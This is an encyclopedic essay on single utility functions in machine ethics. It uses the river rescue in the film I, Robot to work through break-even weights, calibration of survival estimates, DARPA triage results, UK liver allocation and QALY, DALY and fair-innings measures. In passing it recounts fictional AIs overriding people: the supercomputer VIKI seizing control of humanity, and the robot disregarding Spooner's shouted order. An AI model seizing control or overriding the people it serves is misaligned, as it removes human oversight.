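# Single utility functions and the comparison of lives: the child-versus-adult rescue case in machine ethics

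## The rescue case and the calculation behind it

Machine ethics, a field in philosophy and computer science, studies how machines should act when their choices affect people. One approach is to give a machine a scalar utility function, which assigns each outcome one real number so that the machine can rank any two outcomes. This is ordinary engineering for a delivery robot that trades speed against battery charge. It becomes a moral problem when the machine cannot save everyone's life, because the function then has to include a number for each person's survival. A scene in the 2004 science fiction film *I, Robot* reduces the problem to two people and two probabilities, and philosophers and psychologists have used it to argue about what such a machine should do.

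### The scene

The film takes place in Chicago in 2035, where humanoid robots do chores for their owners. Its hero, the detective Del Spooner, distrusts them, and he tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin why. According to a review on IMDb, a truck rammed his car and a second car, and both cars sank into a river. The second car carried a 12-year-old girl named Sarah. A passing robot could save only one of them. According to The Daily Beast, Spooner screamed at the robot to save Sarah, but it rescued him because it had calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Sarah drowned. Spooner grants that he was "the logical choice", but he objects that 11% was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known it.

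The film's robots follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov devised for his stories, but the laws do not settle this choice. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and the robot in the river breaks it whichever person it saves. The Second Law requires a robot to obey humans unless an order conflicts with the First Law. Spooner's shouted order does conflict, because obeying it means leaving him to drown. The robot therefore needs another rule for choosing between two people it is equally bound to save, and it uses the survival figures.

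### How the scene entered machine ethics

The philosopher Christopher Grau wrote about the film in a 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics. He revised and expanded the article in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (2009), and Cambridge University Press published the longer version in a collection as the chapter *There Is No “I” in “Robot”* (2011). Grau asked whether engineers who could build an accurate and effective utilitarian robot ought to do it. Utilitarianism is the family of theories on which an act is right if it produces the greatest net happiness, counting everyone the act affects. Grau can see why the idea appeals to engineers. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of the theory, proposed a "hedonic calculus" that makes right and wrong a matter of numerical calculation, which programmers know how to write.

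Most of the film's plot concerns a different worry about utilitarianism. A supercomputer called VIKI seizes control of the population to stop humanity from destroying itself. Grau relates this to a standard objection to the theory, in which a doctor kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. In the river case, the robot harms nobody for another person's benefit. It can save either of two people, and it saves one. Someone who is certain that the doctor does wrong can still be unsure about the robot's choice, so the river case is better for examining the calculation by itself.

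Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, borrowed the scene from Grau as an example of a film that works as a thought experiment. The method is to describe a choice about which people have firm intuitions, work out what a moral theory implies for that choice, and count a mismatch as evidence against the theory. Here the theory presumably implies saving Spooner, but Spooner's intuition is that the robot should have saved the girl. Mukerji admits that not every philosopher will agree with Spooner. This limits the case as evidence, because the method requires a widely shared intuition and the film mainly presents the intuition of Spooner, who survived.

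Psychologists have measured reactions to robot rescuers, though not to this exact choice. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, open with Spooner's story but test a different rescue. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three men land in the sea. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. In the first of eight experiments, participants judged the robot more harshly for saving the motorboaters than for saving the fisherman, but did not do so for the human lifeguard. The preference for a robot that saves the innocent man also appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. The preference reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault.

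So people do not simply want a robot to maximise the number of survivors. But the lifeguard story weighs innocence against the number of people saved and does not compare survival odds, so it does not show whether a child's life can outweigh a fourfold difference in the chance of success.

### Expected utility and the break-even weight

The calculation is short. A utility is the number that the function gives to an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

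EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the machine does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The machine calculates EU for every act available to it and does the one with the highest EU.

In the river there are two acts, and each can succeed or fail. Suppose that whoever the robot leaves behind drowns, that the utility of nobody surviving is 0, and that one survivor counts 1 whoever it is. Then:

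EU(go to the adult) = 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45

EU(go to the child) = 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.11

The robot goes to the adult. When both lives are given equal value, expected utility is just the expected number of survivors, which is clearly higher if the robot goes to the adult than if it goes to the child.

Now let the child's life count w times as much as the adult's. Her rescue scores 0.11 × w, and it draws level with his when

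0.11 × w = 0.45, so w = 0.45 / 0.11 ≈ 4.09

The break-even weight is the number of times the adult's life the child's life must count for the two rescues to have equal expected utility, here about 4.09. At a weight of 4, rescuing the child scores 0.44, just below the adult's 0.45, so the robot should still save the adult. At 5, rescuing her scores 0.55, and the robot should go to her. Spooner and a robot of this kind therefore disagree only about whether anything justifies a weight above 4.09.

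The scene gives the girl's age but omits some of the facts that might justify giving her life more weight. The calculation here assumes that Spooner is 35 and that either of them would live to 80 if rescued, neither of which comes from the film. The girl would then have 68 more years and Spooner 45, a ratio of about 1.5, so her longer remaining life alone does not justify a weight near 4.09.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

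The usual argument that one number can be enough rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns an agent that chooses among gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to meet four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
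- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks the child's survival above the adult's, and the adult's above nobody's, then some gamble between the child's survival and nobody's is exactly as good, for this agent, as the adult's survival for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers one gamble to another, it keeps that preference when the same chance of some third outcome replaces an equal share of each.

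An agent that meets all four behaves as if it had a utility function and always preferred the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing either does not change the break-even weight, because that weight is a ratio of two differences in utility, one between the child surviving and nobody surviving, and the other between the adult surviving and nobody surviving.

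The theorem also suggests a way to find the number. A designer can set the utility of nobody surviving at 0 and of the child surviving at 1, then offer the machine a choice between saving the adult for certain and saving the child with probability p. The value of p at which the machine is indifferent is its utility for the adult's survival. A robot that is indifferent at p = 0.5 values the child's survival twice as much as the adult's, but would still go to the adult in the river case. It would go to the child only if its p were below 0.11/0.45, or about 0.24.

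The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these robots to another. If Spooner applied a weight of 5 in every gamble of this sort, his preferences would meet the axioms just as well as those of a robot with a weight of 1. So would those of a machine that gave each police officer fifty times the weight of anyone else. The theorem only encodes the agent's existing preferences as a number. It takes separate arguments to decide what that number should be and whether it measures happiness, moral worth or anything else beyond the agent's own choices.

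The theorem also applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms. A rescuer who prefers any chance of saving a child, however tiny, to the certain rescue of an adult violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function of this kind can represent that preference. If this preference is a serious mistake, it is a moral one, and the mathematics does not prove it.

### Maximising utility without being a utilitarian

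A machine can maximise a utility function without being utilitarian, because "utility" has two meanings. In decision theory, it is a number that represents an agent's preferences. Bentham tied it to pleasure and pain, which a utilitarian adds up over everyone involved. A robot that assigned 1 to its owner's survival and 0 to anyone else's could maximise expected utility perfectly while ignoring almost everyone's happiness. A utilitarian also need not calculate when deciding what to do. Philosophers distinguish utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging acts, from utilitarianism as a decision procedure, and someone who accepts only the standard might tell lifeguards to follow a simple drill.

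The film's robot could belong to several of these types. Grau rightly hedges when he writes that it "apparently" chose to maximise utility by pursuing the goal most likely to succeed. A robot would save Spooner if it counted expected survivors, if it compared chances of success and assigned no values to lives, or if it was a thorough utilitarian that expected three times as much happiness from the girl's survival as from his. If the robot was maximising expected utility, its choice shows only that it did not value the girl's life at more than 4.09 times Spooner's.

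### Two readings of Spooner's complaint

Grau is not sure that Spooner's reaction makes good sense, but he offers two ways to understand it. The first is that the robot got the values wrong. The girl presumably has a long life ahead of her, is probably capable of great joy, and has many friends and relatives who might be devastated by her death. Spooner is approaching early middle age, is cynical and grumpy, and has few friends, some disgruntled exes and one elderly grandmother. Grau borrows the idea of pot odds from poker, where a long shot is worth a bet if the pot is large enough. He doesn't say how large the pot must be, but by the break-even weight, the girl's survival would have to be worth more than about four times Spooner's.

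On the other reading, the robot should not have calculated at all. Its fault was to treat the choice as arithmetic, which Grau describes as a sort of moral blindness, and better figures would not have corrected it. He thinks this is closer to what Spooner means, and calls the wrong-values reading "a bit of a stretch". His evidence is a later scene in which Spooner orders the robot Sonny to save Calvin when Sonny was about to help him defeat VIKI and, as Spooner sees it, save humanity. In both scenes a human would supposedly make the rescue without reflection, while a robot has what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "one thought too many". Grau himself does not think that this objection carries over easily from humans to robots, and he rejects utilitarian robots on other grounds.

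Audiences have interpreted Spooner's complaint in two ways. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, he believes that a 12-year-old is more worth saving than an adult, which is a claim about values. According to Time's *ROBOT* (2007), he believes that saving the child was the honourable choice, which sounds more like a refusal to calculate.

Spooner's words fit neither reading perfectly. Someone who objected to any use of numbers would have little reason to add that 11% is enough. The line sounds more like a threshold rule, under which the robot saves the child once the child has a reasonable chance, however good the adult's chances are. Such a rule uses probabilities, but no single weight on the child's life relative to the adult's can reproduce all its choices. If the threshold is 10%, the rule sends the robot to a child with an 11% chance even if the adult's rescue is certain, which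 would require a weight above 1/0.11, or about 9.1. But if the child's chance is 9% and the adult's is 45%, the rule sends the robot to the adult, which would require a weight below 5.

If the robot's calculation was wrong, the error could have entered at several points. The first is the survival estimates, because each score is proportional to one of them. The second is the value placed on each life, including the source of those weights, which somebody must supply or the machine must learn. The third is the adding up of gains and losses that fall on different people, which treats the man's better chance as making up for the girl's loss of hers. The fourth is the handling of any other objective, such as obeying the order Spooner screamed at the robot, which must either go into the same total or be governed by a separate rule. The fifth is the rule for choosing an act. Here the robot always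 picks the highest score, which excludes a lottery and the possibility that the two rescues are not comparable. A critic who thinks the robot should never have calculated could accept every step as sound arithmetic and still object.

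## Estimating each person's chance of survival

Spooner quotes two percentages, but the film never explains how the robot arrived at them. Each person either drowns or lives, so nobody can measure a 45% chance of survival directly. The natural interpretation of Spooner's 45% is as a frequency, meaning that about 45 of every 100 people in his condition would live if a robot went to them.

A machine would normally get such a figure from a statistical model. Engineers collect records of past casualties, which list what rescuers could measure at the time (pulse, breathing rate, injuries, minutes under water) and whether the person lived. They then choose a formula that turns the measurements into a number between 0 and 1, and adjust it until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A common choice is logistic regression:

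p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated chance of survival, the x's are the measurements and the b's are the coefficients that the engineers fit to the records. At the river, the robot would enter its sensor readings for each person and get 0.45 for one and 0.11 for the other.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its percentages match actual survival rates, so that about 11% of the casualties it gives an 11% chance survive. Expected utility calculations need calibrated percentages, not just a correct ranking, because they multiply each percentage by the value of a life. Suppose a faulty model outputs the square of each true probability. It would give the adult about 20% and the child about 1.2%. The order is still right, but the break-even weight has risen from 4.09 to almost 17. If the designer had given the child a weight of 10, the robot would now rescue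 the adult, when it would have rescued the child using the true probabilities.

Some tests of medical models would not detect this fault. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest in which algorithms predicted which trauma patients would need life-saving treatment. In two of the three tasks, DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) score only the order in which an algorithm ranks patients or time slots, so squaring all its outputs would leave its score unchanged.

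A well-calibrated model can also give a misleading estimate for one person. Suppose half the casualties in the records resemble Spooner, with a 45% chance of survival, and half resemble Sarah, with an 11% chance. A model that ignored every measurement and gave everyone 28% would be perfectly calibrated, since 28% of them do survive. But it would score the two rescues equally, so it couldn't help the robot choose between them. Adding measurements helps, but Sarah may still differ from people with the same readings in some way the sensors don't detect.

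The problem is worse for groups with few records. Suppose a model gave each of 1,000 past casualties an 11% chance of survival, and 110 of them lived, including 20 of the 50 children and 90 of the 950 adults. The model is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but its estimate is far too low for the children, 40% of whom survived. Using 40% instead of 11% lowers the break-even weight to about 1.1.

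Engineers can check calibration for children separately, but the result is imprecise when the group is small. If one of nine comparable children in the records survived, the survival rate is 11%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) runs from below 1% to about 48%. That range includes the adult's 45%. With 100 survivors among 900 children, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 9% to 13%.

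### What a rescue adds

The calculation so far has assumed that whoever the robot leaves behind drowns. Without that assumption, each person needs two figures: s, the chance of surviving if the robot comes, and u, the chance of surviving if it does not. The expected number of survivors is then:

Go to the adult: s(adult) + u(child)

Go to the child: s(child) + u(adult)

The first total is larger only if s − u is larger for the adult than for the child, so the relevant figure is how much the rescue raises each person's chance of survival.

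With the girl's unaided chance kept at zero, a rescue attempt adds 0.11 to her chance of survival and 0.45 − u(adult) to the adult's. His gain is larger only if his chance of escaping unaided is below 34%. If that chance were 40%, going to him would produce 0.45 expected survivors and going to her would produce 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51, so the robot should go to the girl even if it values both lives equally. Even a 20% chance would lower the break-even weight from 4.09 to about 2.3. A man in a sinking car may have almost no chance of getting out alone, in which case the robot's choice stands, but the 45% figure alone does not establish this. If the film's percentages were the chances of surviving without help, the robot could not use them to choose between the two without knowing how much a rescue would add to each.

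Emergency workers already think along these lines. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026), Derek Paley, who led a University of Maryland team in another part of the DARPA contest, says that certain patients live if a medic reaches them within ten minutes and otherwise die. Reaching those patients in time raises their chance of survival by close to 100 percentage points. The increase is close to zero for someone with a minor wound, who would very likely survive anyway.

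The difference is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. DARPA calls a patient's response to any treatment they didn't receive "unknowable" and uses assumptions instead. In the contest's third task, algorithms allocate hospital beds, surgery, blood, ventilators and evacuations among 50 to 250 simulated casualties, whose data come from real patients. The scoring assumes that patients needed whatever care they received in hospital. It counts those who died as impossible to save, on the assumption that care in a mass-casualty event would be no better.

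That is a sensible simplification for a contest. But a rescue robot that learned from records in this way could repeat the habits of earlier rescuers. If they had always left children with poor odds until last, many of those children would have died, and the robot would learn that such children cannot be saved.

### Acting on a doubtful estimate

Expected utility uses only the mean of an uncertain estimate. Suppose the robot thinks Sarah's chance is either 2% or 20% and considers the two equally likely. If her life has weight w, her rescue scores:

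0.5 × 0.02w + 0.5 × 0.20w = 0.11w

This is the same score it would get if the robot knew her chance was 11%. Defenders of the rule can point out that, over many rescues, a robot that follows accurate mean estimates will save more people than one that lowers its scores for uncertain cases.

The spread does matter if the robot can learn more before it acts. At a weight of 4, it narrowly favors the adult. If a quick scan could show which figure was right, the robot would go to the girl after a reading of 20%, for a score of 0.80, and to the adult after a reading of 2%, for a score of 0.45. The average is about 0.63, so the scan is worthwhile unless the delay would lower the score too much.

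Critics of the rule want poor evidence to count for less even when there is no time to improve it. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability for the second urn can explain that preference, and Ellsberg did not think it was unreasonable. Under a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, someone who is cautious in this way considers every plausible probability and picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

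In the river case, using the lowest plausible estimate of each person's chance of survival would count against the child. If the records include only nine comparable children, her lowest plausible figure is a fraction of 1%, while plentiful records of adults might put Spooner's at about 42%. Her life would need well over 100 times the weight of his for the two to come out equal. Someone who wants to be cautious for the child's sake needs a different rule, such as treating their chances as equal unless the evidence clearly shows a difference.

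Transplant services have dealt with poor evidence by limiting what they try to predict. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that survival after a transplant is difficult to predict with confidence, and that most countries have relied on MELD, a score that predicts only how long a patient will survive on the waiting list. This approach gives priority to urgent cases but does not account for how much a new liver would help.

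### The UK's liver score

In March 2018, the UK adopted a national list for livers from donors who have died by brain-death criteria. The list ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated survival over five years with a liver from this particular donor, minus the same patient's estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. The liver goes first to the compatible patient with the highest score. The two models behind the score use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Age is one of them, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a notice published at the time by the patient charity PSC Support.

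The argument for the score is that livers should be allocated by the difference a transplant makes to survival. Before the change, researchers simulated three ways of allocating livers: by need, which favours patients who would die soonest without a transplant; by utility, which favours those who would live longest with one; and by benefit, which subtracts expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years (years of life gained) across the population. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* makes a similar case using US data. Patients with this liver cancer gained from transplants, but patients without it were likely to gain more from the same organs because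 their own livers were working less well.

The dispute is about age. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe a shift of donor livers from younger to older patients after the score came into use, while death rates evened out across the age range. The five-year limit helps explain how a rule meant to maximise life-years could do this. The river case shows the first part of the effect, because a five-year limit credits the girl and the adult with five years each, which removes her advantage of 68 years to 45.

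Subtracting survival without treatment can then reverse the order. Suppose both people need a liver and either would live to 80 with one. Without it, the child would live three years and the adult one. (The real score covers adults and only some children, so this is an illustration.)

| | Adult, 35 | Child, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 45 | 68 |
| Years of life without one | 1 | 3 |
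| Gain over a lifetime | 44 | 65 |
| Gain within five years | 4 | 2 |

The child gains 21 more years than the adult over a lifetime. If only the first five years are counted, she gains half as much as the adult, because she would have survived most of that period anyway. Younger patients who can survive longer on the waiting list lose priority in the same way, and the decades they could gain are not counted.

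*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* found a similar pattern in patient data. It compared the average survival of patients who did and did not receive a liver, counting years only up to a fixed cut-off. Patients aged 18 to 29 lived longest both with a transplant (12.6 years) and without one (7.6 years), so their benefit was 4.9 years, compared with 6.3 years for patients aged 50 to 69. The youngest adults still gained less than the middle-aged, even though the cut-off was clearly longer than five years.

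NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the results. Its evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that waiting-list deaths fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. This is compatible with the critics' finding, because a five-year rule should do well over two years, and fewer deaths on the list do not show whether the rule gained as many years of life as it could have. Allen and colleagues also write that the service continues to monitor the scheme to keep the score up to date and investigate signs that it may disadvantage some patients.

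A longer horizon would restore some of younger patients' advantage, but it would make the prediction less reliable. To estimate survival 20 years after a transplant, statisticians need data from patients who had the operation at least 20 years ago, under older methods of care. Even the five-year models have been hard to maintain. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant paper for its liver advisory group, reports that the service got unexpected results when it refitted them. The group agreed to change the baseline from the earliest year in which patients had joined the list to the period 2013 to 2016. A patient's score can therefore depend on the choice of reference year, which is unrelated to the patient's condition.

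### What machines can assess today

A rescue robot has to estimate survival from its sensors in a few minutes, whereas transplant teams have blood tests and weeks or months to work with. The best public evidence on what a machine can do under those conditions comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest that ended in November 2026. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. One of the contest's two competitions tested robots and drones on staged disasters, and the other tested algorithms on hospital records.

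The algorithms had to predict which patients needed treatments such as blood transfusion or surgery, and their accuracy depended heavily on the data they had. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), a set of slides by the programme's manager, reports how many of nine teams passed certain levels of balanced accuracy in 2025. Balanced accuracy is the average of an algorithm's success rate on patients who needed a treatment and its success rate on patients who did not, so guessing scores 50%. With vital signs alone, two teams passed 80% on one of the six types of treatment, and none did on the other five. When the algorithms also had injury details, laboratory results and records of earlier procedures, at least one team passed 80% on every type. A robot at a river would be closer to having vital signs alone.

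In the robot competition, machines had to find casualties, identify their injuries, measure heart and breathing rates from a distance and assign evacuation priorities. The decisive round paired them with human medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* allocated half the marks in that round to how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties and did the initial triage, and a fifth to the share of severely injured casualties whom the medics treated in time.

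Paley's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize. Its drones and robot dogs carry cameras, radar and microphones. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) describes how they send medics a map with colour-coded pins for the casualties. The medics then decide what to do. According to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three casualties who seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding.

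These are strong results for finding and sorting people, but neither competition required a machine to estimate a person's chance of survival with and without rescue, which the river calculation needs. The casualties in the robot trials were actors and manikins. RoboScout's operators steered by hand for almost 40% of each run, and Pamplin cautioned that the teams still have to check their models against data from real trauma patients, because they had trained the models mostly in simulated conditions.

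## Putting a value on the life that is saved

To score each rescue, the robot needs a value for each person's survival as well as an accurate estimate of their chance of surviving. It should go to the girl only if the value of her survival is more than about 4.09 times that of Spooner's. Philosophers and health economists have proposed several ways to set such values, mostly for hospitals that cannot treat every patient. Many of these measures favour a 12-year-old over a 35-year-old when both would live to 80, but few come close to that ratio.

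### Counting each life equally

The simplest measure gives every survivor the same value, so the robot rescues the adult. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) defends equal value with what he calls the anti-ageist argument. Each of us stands to lose the rest of our life. Nobody knows how long that will be, and a person with six months left may want them as badly as someone else wants sixty years. If both want to go on living, both suffer the same injustice when rescuers pass them over. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, and thinks it would be invidious to rescue them in order of age.

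In *QALYfying the value of life*, Harris (1987) argues that health services should save as many lives as possible, not as many years of life. Suppose a hospital can give six patients one more year each or, for about the same money, give George seven more years. Treating George would add seven years of life instead of six, but Harris thinks this choice gives no value to the other six patients' lives.

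Critics reply that respecting people equally doesn't mean ignoring how much each stands to gain. *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) argues that, under Harris's rule, postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month matters more than giving a teenager several more decades. Harris accepts that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgement to the patient, so a month that both 90-year-olds want would count in full. He also admits that some cases are awkward for the anti-ageist argument. If one dialysis patient would live for six months and another for ten years, many people would treat the second.

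Harris gives every patient in his main cases the same chance of benefit. The cases therefore don't settle whether people with unequal odds should get equal chances of rescue, which is a question of fairness between claimants.

### Counting years

If a longer life is better for the person who lives it, then saving more years seems better than saving fewer. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, accept this as one reason among several, and note that disaster triage has used it. In the river it gives:

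Go to the adult: 0.45 × 45 = 20.3 expected life-years

Go to the child: 0.11 × 68 = 7.5 expected life-years

The robot still goes to the adult. It would go to the child only if her chance of survival were above about 30%, or if the man were older than about 63.

Her advantage is small because both would live from 35 to 80, and she would gain only the 23 years from 12 to 35 in addition. For her survival to be worth 4.09 times his, those 23 years together would have to be worth about 3.1 times as much as the 45 that follow, or roughly six times as much per year.

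Harris thinks that counting life-years already favours the young too much. If a full life lasts 70 years, saving one 15-year-old gains 55 years and saving two 45-year-olds gains 50, so maximising life-years would mean letting both adults die to save one teenager. In the river case, counting life-years favours saving the adult only because the adult's chance of survival is so much higher than the child's.

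Economists often count future years for less than present ones, which reduces the child's advantage further. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life that begins t years from now is worth e^(−0.03t). The girl would turn 60 in 48 years and Spooner in 25, so that year of life would count about 0.24 for her and about 0.47 for him. Discounting reduces her remaining 68 years to 29.0 and his 45 to 24.7, and the ratio between them falls from 1.51 to about 1.17. Even if she lived forever, her future would be worth only 1.35 times his.

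*Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (2006), edited by Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, describes the puzzle about spending across generations that motivates discounting future health. Eradicating a disease prevents illness forever, so if future health counted in full, the benefits would be unlimited. A society would then have to spend its whole health budget on eradication and research and leave today's patients untreated. Discounting avoids this result. The puzzle doesn't arise in the river case, because the robot is choosing between two people who are both alive now, and neither rescue produces an endless stream of benefits. Critics of discounting say that a year of health isn't worth less just because it comes later, and nothing about the river case counts against their view.

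### Adjusting years for health

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also accounts for how healthy each year is. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in worse health counts as less, and death counts as 0. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale on which a year with moderately impaired mobility counts as 0.85, so ten such years equal eight and a half healthy ones. The economist Alan Williams, one of the measure's main architects, wanted health services to prioritize treatments with a low cost per QALY.

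If both people in the river would recover fully, QALYs give the same result as life-years. If the girl would have moderately impaired mobility for the rest of her life, her 68 remaining years would count as 57.8, and the chance of survival she needs for the robot to choose her would rise from 30% to about 35%. Between two 12-year-olds with the same chance of survival, the robot would choose the one without the impairment, based on the impairment alone.

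Harris calls this double jeopardy. An accident leaves someone disabled, and the disability then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, a discussion of rationing and discrimination, describes the same implication as a conflict between justice and the success of QALYs in promoting total health.

Defenders of QALYs deny that the policy is unfair. *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) describes it as a preference for treatments that help patients more. The paper calls it a tragedy when little can be done for someone, but attributes the unfairness to the world rather than the policy. Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson also defended QALYs against Harris. In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, Harris (1995) replied that the double jeopardy objection still applies to any measure that combines length and quality of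 life to allocate care.

The defence assumes that the disabled patient would gain less. Persad and colleagues doubt this, because someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone else does. If so, saving the non-disabled child would produce no larger benefit, and a robot that applied the 0.85 would be relying on other people's low opinion of the disabled patient's life.

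Harris also objects that QALYs are ageist, since a younger patient usually has more years to gain. The philosopher Michael Lockwood makes nearly the opposite objection. According to *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000), he thinks fairness sometimes requires saving the younger patient even when an older one would gain more, whereas maximising QALYs would favour the older one.

The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that treating people differently by age is unlike treating them differently by race, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. He asks people to imagine dividing a fixed share of health care among the stages of their own lives. If they give less to their seventies than to their fifties, nobody loses out to anyone else, as long as the rule stays the same while people live through both ages. Daniels expects prudent planners to spend first on reaching a normal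 lifespan and only then on living beyond it.

Neither person in the river has reached a normal lifespan, so Daniels's rule does not determine whom to save. Suppose a planner is equally likely to have an accident at 12 or at 35, faces the film's odds, and can arrange a rescue at only one of those ages. The rescue at 35 would add more expected years, so a planner who wanted the longest life would choose it. But Daniels's argument supports favouring children better than it supports favouring adults, because a man of 35 has already had the benefit of any priority for children, while a girl who drowns at 12 will never be old enough to benefit from a priority for adults.

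### Weighting years by age

For many years, the best-known official measure of lost health gave different values to years lived at different ages. The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, counts years that people lose to early death and to ill health. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, gave the most weight to years in adulthood because children and old people depend on adults. The Global Burden of Disease study for 1990, which compared diseases and injuries around the world, used this formula for a year lived at age x:

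weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The weight given to a year of life is 0 at birth, reaches about 1.52 at age 25 and then declines slowly. It is 1.23 at age 12 and 1.43 at 35. To value a rescue, the robot would add up the weights from the person's present age to 80. This gives about 77 for the girl and 44 for Spooner, a ratio of about 1.8. Her advantage is larger than with unweighted years, even though a year at 12 counts for less than a year at 35, because the years that count most are still ahead of her. The standard DALY also discounted future years at 3%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

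Some critics said that a year of life has the same value at any age. Others said the weights lacked good evidence, or complicated the measure without much changing the ranking of diseases. Persad and colleagues objected to the reason for the weights, arguing that if adults' years count for more because others depend on them, then the years of carers and high earners should also count for more. Murray and his colleague Acharya replied that the weights are not unfair in themselves, since everyone potentially lives through every age.

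Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, report that the researchers behind the 2010 edition of the study dropped both the age weights and the discount after consulting 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists. The World Health Organization did the same after its own consultations in late 2012. By then, its researchers used the DALY only to measure lost health, not how much society cares about the loss, and they found age weights hard to justify for that purpose.

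That decision has little bearing on whether a rescuer should consider age, and it made little difference to the comparison between a child and an adult. According to Mathers and Stevens, the old method counted the death of a boy aged 10 to 14 as 37.3 lost years and that of a man aged 35 to 39 as 24.9, a ratio of 1.5. With the same life table but no weights or discounting, the figures are 67.9 and 43.1, a ratio of about 1.6.

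### A fair innings

The measures so far count only the years a person has left. In a fair innings argument, the years a person has already had also matter. Harris discusses a version in which everyone is entitled to about 70 years and anything beyond that is a bonus. In this version, rescuers who cannot save everyone should put people under 70 ahead of those who have reached it. Among people under 70, age makes no difference, and if nothing else separates them, Harris would do something like toss a coin.

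Spooner and the girl are both under 70, so this version gives neither priority. If the robot maximised the expected number of people who reach 70, it would again compare 0.45 with 0.11.

Harris sees a problem with the threshold. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine, the 30-year-old can say that her rival has already had ten years more than she has. The same argument works for any two ages, so the rule could become "always save the younger person". Harris considers a reply that compares living a full life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, allowing someone four minutes is no fairer than allowing them three, because neither is enough. He isn't fully convinced, since people value living through more of life even if they don't complete it. He ends with a vaguer rule, under which age counts only when reasonable people would agree that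 one person is nearing old age and the other is not. This rule would not favour the girl, because reasonable people would not agree that a man of 35 is nearing old age.

In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) replaces the threshold with a sliding scale. Tsuchiya explains that Williams gives more weight to a patient's gains the further the patient's expected lifetime health falls short of a fair innings. Williams treats the fair innings as an aversion to inequality in lifetime health, and concludes that it requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

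To apply this to the river case, suppose the weight is 70 divided by the age at which the person would otherwise die. (This is an illustration, not Williams's own formula.) The girl's gains then have a weight of 5.8 and Spooner's a weight of 2. Her rescue scores 0.11 × 68 × 5.8, or about 44, and his scores 0.45 × 45 × 2, or about 41, so the robot goes to the girl.

But it does so for a questionable reason. Her weight is high because she would otherwise die at 12, yet the calculation applies it to all 68 of her extra years, including those after 70. At 60, a year of her life would still count almost three times as much as a year of Spooner's at the same age. A weight based on a person's present shortfall makes sense for a gain of a few months, but when a rescue would add decades, the weight should fall as the life gets longer.

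### Extra weight for shorter lives

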